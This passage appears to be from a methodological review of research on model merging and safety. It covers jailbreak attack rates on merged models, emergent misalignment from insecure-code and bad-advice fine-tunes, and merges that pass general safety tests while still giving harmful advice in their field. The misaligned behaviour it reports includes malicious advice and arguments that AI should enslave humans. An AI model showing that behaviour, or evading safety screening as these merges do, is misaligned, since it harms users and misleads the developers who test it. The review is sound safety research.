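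The effect of mathematics training depends on the base. At a coefficient of 0.6, measured attack success falls by 10 points on Qwen and rises by 16 on Mistral. Because the direction changes, no change of scale would remove this interaction between the skill and the base. Ma and colleagues attribute it to Mistral's weaker safety training. That is plausible, but Mistral differs from the other two models in many other ways, and each base had its own mathematics adapter, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. The comparison also doesn't involve a second fine-tune.

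### The gain that came from copyright requests

Ma and colleagues found that most of the apparent safety gain in the Qwen and Llama scores came from how they had scored copyright requests, so those scores alone don't show that mathematics training reinforces safety training.

HarmBench, the source of the prompts, includes requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, and its official scoring for these checks whether the response reproduces the text word for word. Ma and colleagues instead used their two judge models for every prompt. When they applied the official check to a subset of the copyright responses from the bases and the mathematics merges, it flagged none of them, while the judges had flagged 21%.

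A model can therefore appear safer just by giving fewer responses that the judges wrongly flag. Suppose a quarter of the prompts concern copyright, and the false-alarm rate on them falls from 40% to zero (invented numbers). Attack success over all the prompts then falls by 10 points, as much as the decline on Qwen, although the model gives no fewer harmful responses. This judge error differs between models, so it doesn't cancel out when they are compared. Even a real gain would be a side effect of the skill, not synergy.

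### Fixed prompts and adaptive attacks

Ma and colleagues also attacked some of the models more persistently, using 50 of the prompts. One kind of attack searches automatically for wording that gets past a particular model. Another tries several well-known disguises and keeps the least refusing response. Fixed prompts and disguises ranked the models very differently:

| Base | Unmerged, fixed prompts | Unmerged, disguises | Mathematics merge, fixed prompts | Mathematics merge, disguises |
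|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 76% | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 54% | 14% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 64% | 2% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 16% | 14% | 14% |

Gemma looks like the safest model on fixed prompts, but after merging, disguised prompts break its safety 60% of the time. Phi-4-mini looks slightly less safe than Gemma on fixed prompts but resists disguised ones far better. Llama's mathematics merges also resist them fairly well, failing 22% to 24% of the time.

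These results are a good reason to test merged models with stronger attacks, but they don't show that merging caused the weakness. Gemma was already at 64% before any merge. Measuring the side effect of adding mathematics requires comparing each model before and after the merge, and the evidence from those comparisons is weak. On Qwen2.5-14B, the mathematics merge raised attack success by 6 points on fixed prompts and 16 with disguises, but lowered it by 10 under automatic search. With only 50 prompts, the differences for disguises and automatic search have standard errors of roughly 7 to 10 points, so even the direction of the side effect is uncertain.

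### Can the weights predict the side effect?

Ma and colleagues looked for a warning sign that developers could calculate before merging. They compared each base model with a version whose refusals had been removed, and used the difference to identify a "safety subspace", a small set of directions in the weights that affect refusal. They then measured how much of each task vector lay in this subspace. The share was about 99% for the uncensored fine-tunes from the same source and about 0.1% for the mathematics fine-tunes.

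But a low share doesn't guarantee safety. Mistral's mathematics vector was as far outside the subspace as Qwen's and Llama's, yet attack success rose by 16 points. A different uncensored model, also with a share of 0.1%, raised Qwen's attack success from 20% to 47%. Ma and colleagues therefore describe the measure as a detector for one method of removing refusals, not a general safety test.

Removing the part of the task vector inside the subspace repaired the damage from the first uncensored fine-tune, lowering attack success on Qwen from 46% to 18%. It barely helped with the second, where attack success went from 47% to 45%. These repairs show that part of one task vector caused a side effect, but not how two fine-tunes would combine.

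### One more merge would test for an interaction

SkillSafe-Bench already contains the single-component models needed to test for interaction. One test would add both the mathematics and the uncensored fine-tune to Qwen at 0.6. The base scores 19.5%, mathematics 9.3% and uncensored 47.2%, so simple addition predicts 37% for the merge and the log-odds rule predicts 27%. On Mistral, the predictions are 76% and 74%. With plain addition, the test would need one new model per base, run on the same 400 prompts. The researchers would first need to score the copyright requests correctly on all four models, or the merge's score could include the false gain from mathematics.

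### A suppressed behavior that returns

In *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, Zou (2026) merged two adapters for Qwen3-14B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. One was trained on medical text and the other on following instructions. Zou merged them with weights α and 1 − α, varying α in steps of 0.2. As the medical adapter's share rose, the model began to write out its reasoning again, even when the prompt forbade it. Zou also reports that performance didn't decline steadily as that share rose.

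Zou attributes this to a conflict between the adapters, in which the medical adapter restores a behavior that the instruction adapter suppresses. But the instruction adapter also gets weaker at every step, so dilution alone might bring the behavior back. The paper's headline figure, a 3- to 15-fold increase in leaked reasoning, doesn't show which explanation is right because, according to its formula, it compares the medical adapter alone (α = 1) with the instruction adapter alone (α = 0), and neither is a merge.

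Prompt wording also has a large effect. An unmodified Qwen3-8B left traces of reasoning in 1% to 2% of responses when mildly asked not to show it, but in 64% to 72% when given a strict ban that named the forbidden marker. A study that changed the prompt along with the mixture could easily attribute an effect of the wording to the adapters.

The uneven decline is the most interesting part, because it could reveal an interaction that a test at one coefficient would miss or misread. Here is an invented example in which the base follows 40% of instructions:

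| α | Medical adapter alone, at α | Instruction adapter alone, at 1 − α | Additive prediction | Merge | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38% | 80% | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 35% | 74% | 69% | 55% | −14 |
| 0.6 | 31% | 65% | 56% | 66% | +10 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 52% | 38% | 38% | 0 |

The effects are antagonistic at α = 0.4, synergistic at 0.6, and additive at 0.2 and 0.8, so a test at only one of these values would not show how the pair interacts across merges.

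The merge's score also falls to 55% and then recovers to 66%, which additive effects can't produce here. As α rises, the medical adapter does more harm and the instruction adapter helps less, so their sum can only fall. The same holds for log-odds or any other scale that keeps the scores in the same order. A real dip and recovery would therefore rule out additivity on every such scale, provided that each adapter's own curve never changes direction. To make this argument for the real adapters, Zou would need to publish the scores along the sweep with their margins of error and test each adapter alone at the same strengths.

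## What happens when misaligned fine-tunes are merged?

Some fine-tunes make a model harmful far beyond the subject of their training, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025) described models that were trained to write insecure code and then also gave malicious advice on other subjects and argued that AI should enslave humans. In a follow-up, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026), GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to selected general questions about 20% of the time after training on 6,000 insecure coding tasks, compared with 0% before. The rate for GPT-4.1 was about 50%. When the training examples included a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching security, the model didn't develop emergent misalignment. Other researchers produced the effect by training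 models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

The effect depends heavily on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently across training seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. The merging results below come from a few open models, so they may not hold for others. (Calculations on published scores are again not in the papers unless the text says so.)

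### Merging two misaligned adapters

Zhou and Rodolà merged two public adapters for the same base, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. The adapters taught different subjects, but both made the model broadly misaligned. The coefficients always summed to 1. To measure what survived, they divided the merge's rate of broad misalignment by the weighted mean of its parents' rates, so 100% means that the merge is as misaligned as that mean. For comparison, the benign rows show how much of its own misalignment the medical adapter kept when a benign adapter diluted it:

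| Partner's share of the merge | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 83% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | 78% | 37% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 88% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner | 77% | 19% | 1% | 0% |

The misaligned pair kept 83% to 96% across all seven mixtures tested. Each score is based on 480 answers. If the true rate were 25%, sampling alone would give the percentages in the table a standard error of about 8 points, so the dips and rises in the first and third rows may be noise.

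At equal weights, the two adapters seem to reinforce each other strongly. Suppose each adapter alone makes an invented 30% of answers misaligned at full strength. The Qwen merge would then make 28.5% of answers misaligned, while the medical adapter at half strength would make only 0.3% misaligned. If the financial adapter also kept 1% of its effect at half strength, simple addition would give 0.6% for the merge, and Bliss would give almost the same figure.

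But the financial adapter holds up better when diluted. When Zhou and Rodolà replaced a quarter of each adapter with a random one, the financial adapter kept 87% of its broad misalignment on Qwen and the medical adapter 38%. On Llama, the figures were 60% and 36%. They show the financial adapter's half-strength result only as a point on a graph, and the size of the apparent synergy depends on it:

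| Share of its effect the financial adapter keeps at half strength | Simple addition predicts | Interaction contrast on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | +27.9 points |
| 50% | 15.3% | +13.2 points |
| 87% | 26.4% | +2.1 points |

The parents' absolute rates are also missing, and they may be far apart. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested published Qwen2.5-14B adapters trained on the same two kinds of advice, using a different judge and different questions. The medical adapter gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the financial adapter 29.2%. At those rates, a merge that kept 95% of the parents' mean would give misaligned answers 17% of the time. The financial adapter alone could reach that rate at half strength if it kept 58% of its effect, and the two adapters' effects would then simply add.

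With simple addition as the baseline, the case for synergy is stronger on Llama. The financial adapter kept 60% of its effect at three-quarters strength and presumably no more than that at half strength. The merge therefore exceeds the additive prediction unless the financial adapter's full-strength rate is more than about three times the medical adapter's.

### Substitution explains most of the apparent synergy

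The same merges look close to additive under Loewe's rule, which predicts that an average will score between its full-strength parents. If both parents score 30%, the rule predicts 30%, and the Qwen merge is 1.5 points lower. If they score 6.7% and 29.2%, the merge's 17% falls within the predicted range. That range is too wide to rule out an interaction, but the published scores can be explained without one. On this reading, the financial adapter replaces the half of the medical adapter that averaging removed.

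Zhou and Rodolà describe the result as preservation and do not claim synergy. Another of their experiments shows how misleading the term "synergy" could be. They kept a random half of the changes in a single misaligned adapter and deleted the rest. The remaining half produced about 1% of the original broad misalignment on both models. The deleted half was also random, so it should produce about as little by itself. Adding the two halves together restores the original adapter and all of its misalignment. Subtracting the halves' separate effects from the full effect would leave an interaction contrast of about 98% of the full effect, even though both halves come from one fine-tune.

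This "synergy" reflects only a steep dose-response curve, as in a self-merge. Merging the medical and financial adapters could work similarly if both push the model toward the same kind of behavior.

Nadaf provides evidence that the medical, financial and extreme-sports adapters change Qwen in similar ways. The study compared how each adapter shifts Qwen's internal activations, after removing a component common to all three. The remaining shifts had an average similarity of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same direction, compared with 0.11 for random adapters put through the same procedure. Training on financial advice also raised a measure of misalignment on medical questions, and training on medical advice raised it on financial questions, though by much less.

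Even if two adapters produce similar activations, one may not be able to replace the other at every dose. Testing this would require measuring each adapter's full dose-response curve. Averaging two retrained copies of the medical adapter would also show whether the small shortfall in the mixed pair is related to the difference between medicine and finance.

### A merge can pass a general safety test and still give harmful advice

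When a misaligned adapter is merged with a benign one, its broad misalignment fades before the narrow behavior it learned directly. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two using eight general questions, such as what to do when bored, and matching questions set in the adapter's field, such as what to do when bored in a hospital. They wrote the financial versions themselves because the adapters' creators had published only medical ones.

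They tested four adapters at seven dilutions each. The narrow behavior survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 comparisons, and broad misalignment did in none. With the medical adapter at 60% strength, Qwen kept 37% of its bad medical advice but only 10% of its broad misalignment. The pattern was the same when they repeated the test on Llama with two other benign partners, and when they changed the cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned.

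Suppose the undiluted medical adapter gives harmful answers to 30% of general questions and 60% of medical ones (invented numbers). At 60% strength, those rates would fall to 3% and about 22%. A developer who asked 50 independent general questions would have a 22% chance of seeing no harmful answers, even though the model would still answer more than a fifth of medical questions harmfully.

The merge method can widen this gap. When a benign partner made up 30% of a Qwen merge, plain averaging kept 34% of the broad misalignment and 50% of the narrow behavior, while TIES kept 8% of the first and 30% of the second. TIES reduced both harms further, but a general test would be much more likely to miss the harm that remained.

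Zhou and Rodolà think the narrow behavior lasts longer because the adapter stores it more redundantly. When they kept random subsets of an adapter's weight changes, without merging it with another adapter, the narrow behavior survived better in all 30 comparisons. The broad behavior's earlier loss also fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that, during training, broad misalignment appears only after the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. Scaling an adapter down doesn't retrace its training, but in both cases the broad behavior seems to require more of the weight change.

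Screening should therefore include questions from the field in which each component was trained. Matching the format of the training data may also help, because Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in models trained on insecure code, including some models that had shown no misalignment on the ordinary questions. Both are harder for a developer who downloads an adapter and may not know what its training data looked like.

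The interaction contrast requires testing each adapter at the coefficient it has in the merge, but a safety check that used only those tests could pass two adapters whose merge is misaligned. At half strength, the medical adapter looks almost harmless on general questions. If its partner did too, both would pass, and their average could still have nearly the full rate of misalignment. Testing each adapter at full strength would reveal the problem before the merge.

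### Training together and adding weights can produce different kinds of synergy

Training one model on both datasets can produce synergy because the second dataset can change what the model learns from the first. The model may gain an ability that neither single fine-tune has and that no sum of their weights can recover. These studies provide clear evidence of synergy from joint training in one case and weak evidence in another, but they don't show that adding weights creates a new behavior.

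The clearer case involves activation oracles, which are unrelated to misalignment. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. One use is to expose secrets. In a test based on the game Taboo, a target model has learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle must name the word from the target's activations, a task it was not trained on.

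Zhou and Rodolà took two of the released oracles for Qwen3-8B, one trained to classify text from activations and one trained to answer questions about a model's instructions. They compared these parents, and many merges of them, with an oracle trained on both datasets:

| Oracle | Secret words recovered |
|---|---|
| Either parent | at most 9.5% |
| Merges of the parents | 6.2% to 12.6% |
| Joint training | 23.7% |

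The scores cover only prompts on which the base model failed to reveal the word, so the base model scores zero. Even if both parents scored 9.5%, adding their scores would predict 19%, and joint training beat that by nearly 5 points. The best merge beat both parents but reached only about half of the joint oracle's score. We can't calculate that merge's interaction contrast without the parents' scores at the coefficients used in the merge.

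Joint training also used more data than either parent alone. The recipe published by Karvonen and colleagues used 336,000 classification examples and 64,000 questions about instructions. When they kept the total at 400,000 but added a third kind of task, the oracle improved on most tests. It improved further when they expanded the full mixture to a million examples, so both variety and quantity help. Training a joint oracle on only as many examples as the classification parent would show how much variety contributed to the 23.7%.

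### Why merging couldn't recreate the joint oracle

Zhou and Rodolà chose the coefficients α and β that brought ατA + βτB, the weighted sum of the parents' task vectors, as close as possible to the joint oracle's task vector. This sum accounted for 37% of the oracle vector's squared length on Qwen and 30% on Gemma-2-9B, and no other choice of α and β could account for more. Using different coefficients for each part of the network raised the share by only 3 percentage points.

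Those percentages need a control, because retraining the joint oracle with a new seed would give a different task vector, much of which might also lie outside the span of the first. A large distance in weight space therefore doesn't prove that the missing part contains a new ability. The best reconstruction is also only about 61% (the square root of 0.37) as long as the original vector, so some of its weakness could come from dilution.

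The reconstruction alone recovered 9.7% of the secret words, and the missing part recovered none when added to the base without the reconstruction. Gradually adding the missing part to the reconstruction raised the score almost linearly, up to the joint oracle's 23.7%.

These scores complete the four-model comparison, with 0% for the base, 9.7% and 0% for the two parts, and 23.7% for both together. The interaction contrast is 14 points, which is potentiation because one part has no effect alone. However, Zhou and Rodolà obtained both parts by splitting one trained adapter, as they did with the random halves of a misaligned adapter. The contrast therefore shows that pieces of one fine-tune can depend on one another, but not that two separately trained fine-tunes would work together as well.

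### Spreading bad advice across four subjects

Nadaf tested the effect of variety while holding the amount of data fixed. Each training run on Qwen2.5-14B used at most about 230,000 tokens of bad answers. One model was trained on the full amount, split equally among insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice. Four other models were each trained on one of these subjects, using the same examples as in the mixture and therefore a quarter of the tokens.

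The main measure was a probability instead of a judge's verdict. For each of 52 distinct prompts, Nadaf took misaligned answers written in advance and recorded how much training raised the logarithm of their probability. The unit is the nat, and a rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. The rises were large because they covered whole answers rather than single tokens:

| Model | Rise for misaligned answers |
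|---|---|
| Code, quarter budget | 108.6 nats |
| Medicine, quarter budget | 117.9 nats |
| Finance, quarter budget | 122.8 nats |
| Sports, quarter budget | 122.9 nats |
| All four, trained together | 128.2 nats |
| All four adapters, merged at full strength | 115.6 nats |
| Four benign subjects, trained together | 115.2 nats |

The mixture reached 128.2 nats, far below the 472.2 that simple addition predicts. This gap is weak evidence of extreme antagonism, or of any other interaction between the subjects, because the measure had already leveled off. Training on insecure code gave 105.6 nats with an eighth of the budget and 111.8 with all of it, and no model in the study went above 128.2.

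Nadaf used the merge as the control instead. If training only added a separate weight change for each subject, training on all four together would produce the same weights as adding the four adapters, and both models would get the same score, even on a measure that levels off. The jointly trained model scored 12.6 nats higher than the merge (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0).

The second control tests whether any varied training would have the same effect. It used secure code, good medical advice and two sets of technical questions, with the same total budget. This benign mixture raised the probability of misaligned answers by 115.2 nats, and the bad mixture raised it by 13.0 nats more. Most of the rise in every row therefore has little to do with bad advice. Both controls are subtracted from the same score, so they don't confirm the result independently.

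### Did training together help, or did merging hurt?

The 12.6-nat gap between joint training and merging could arise because joint training improves the model or because merging makes it worse. Joint training beat the best single-subject model by 5.3 nats, while the merge fell 7.3 nats below it. More than half of the gap therefore comes from the merge doing worse than one of its own components.

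Nadaf argues that adding weights can't be the source of the positive gap, because merging lowers scores here. Merging can't have raised the jointly trained model's score, but a poor merge widens the gap by lowering the control's score. The coefficients may be part of the problem, because the merge adds four adapters at full strength and the study reports no merge with smaller coefficients.

The training schedule is another possible reason. Nadaf writes that every run had the same number of steps and the same number of tokens per step. If that is literally true, each quarter-budget model went through its examples four times, so the merge would combine four times as much training as the joint model received. The merged and joint models would then differ even if training only accumulated weight changes. The schedule might also explain why the budget made so little difference to the single-subject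 scores.

The pairs of subjects show the same ambiguity. The full margin in the last column is the rise for misaligned answers minus the rise for aligned ones:

| Subjects | Trained together | Merged | Gap for misaligned answers | Gap on the full margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and medicine | 123.9 | 124.0 | −0.1 | −4.7 |
| Code and finance | 123.9 | 124.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Finance and sports | 121.8 | 115.8 | +6.0 | −3.0 |
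| All four | 128.2 | 115.6 | +12.6 | −9.2 |

The full-margin gaps for the pairs are not in the paper. Only the finance and sports pair had a clear positive gap for misaligned answers. Its joint model scored 0.6 nats above the finance model trained on the same half budget, while the merge scored 5.4 nats below it, so nearly all of the apparent benefit of training together in that pair comes from the loss caused by merging.

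### The sign depends on which answers count

Training also made aligned answers more likely, by 83.9 nats for joint training on all four subjects and 62.1 for the merge. Subtracting these increases from the increases for misaligned answers leaves a full margin of 44.4 nats for joint training and 53.5 for the merge. On this measure, the merge moved the model's preference further toward misaligned answers, and the gap (joint training minus the merge) changes from +12.6 to −9.2 nats, with an interval from −12.9 to −5.4.

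The result reverses because the two readouts measure different things, not because a scale was stretched or compressed. Nadaf chose the rise for misaligned answers as the main measure before the experiment, which protects against picking the favorable result afterwards. But a model can become more likely to write both kinds of answer without becoming more inclined to choose the misaligned one. The full margin compares the two directly, so it seems at least as relevant to behavior. The comparison with benign data is more stable, falling from 13.0 to 6.3 nats but remaining positive.

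Even the favorable result, an interaction of 12.6 nats, was about a quarter of the threshold for importance. Before the run, Nadaf set that threshold at 40% of the average rise from one subject at half budget, which made it 47.3 nats. The interaction's published interval lies entirely within 47.3 nats of zero, so by the study's own standard the effect would normally count as real but too small to matter. Nadaf doesn't claim equivalence, because each of the four single-subject models had only one training seed.

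A judge's ratings of the models' actual answers did not confirm the effect either. The four-subject model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for the single-subject models, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.15). The finance-only model reached 29.9%. The code-and-finance model was the most misaligned, at 41.0%, although that pair had shown no gap between joint training and merging. The benign mixture produced misaligned answers only 1.0% of the time, even though it raised the probability of the prepared misaligned answers nearly as much as the bad mixtures did.

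Nadaf did not have the judge score any of the merged adapters, so nobody knows whether joint training produced more misaligned behavior than merging. Generating and judging answers from the four existing merges would show whether it did, without training another model.
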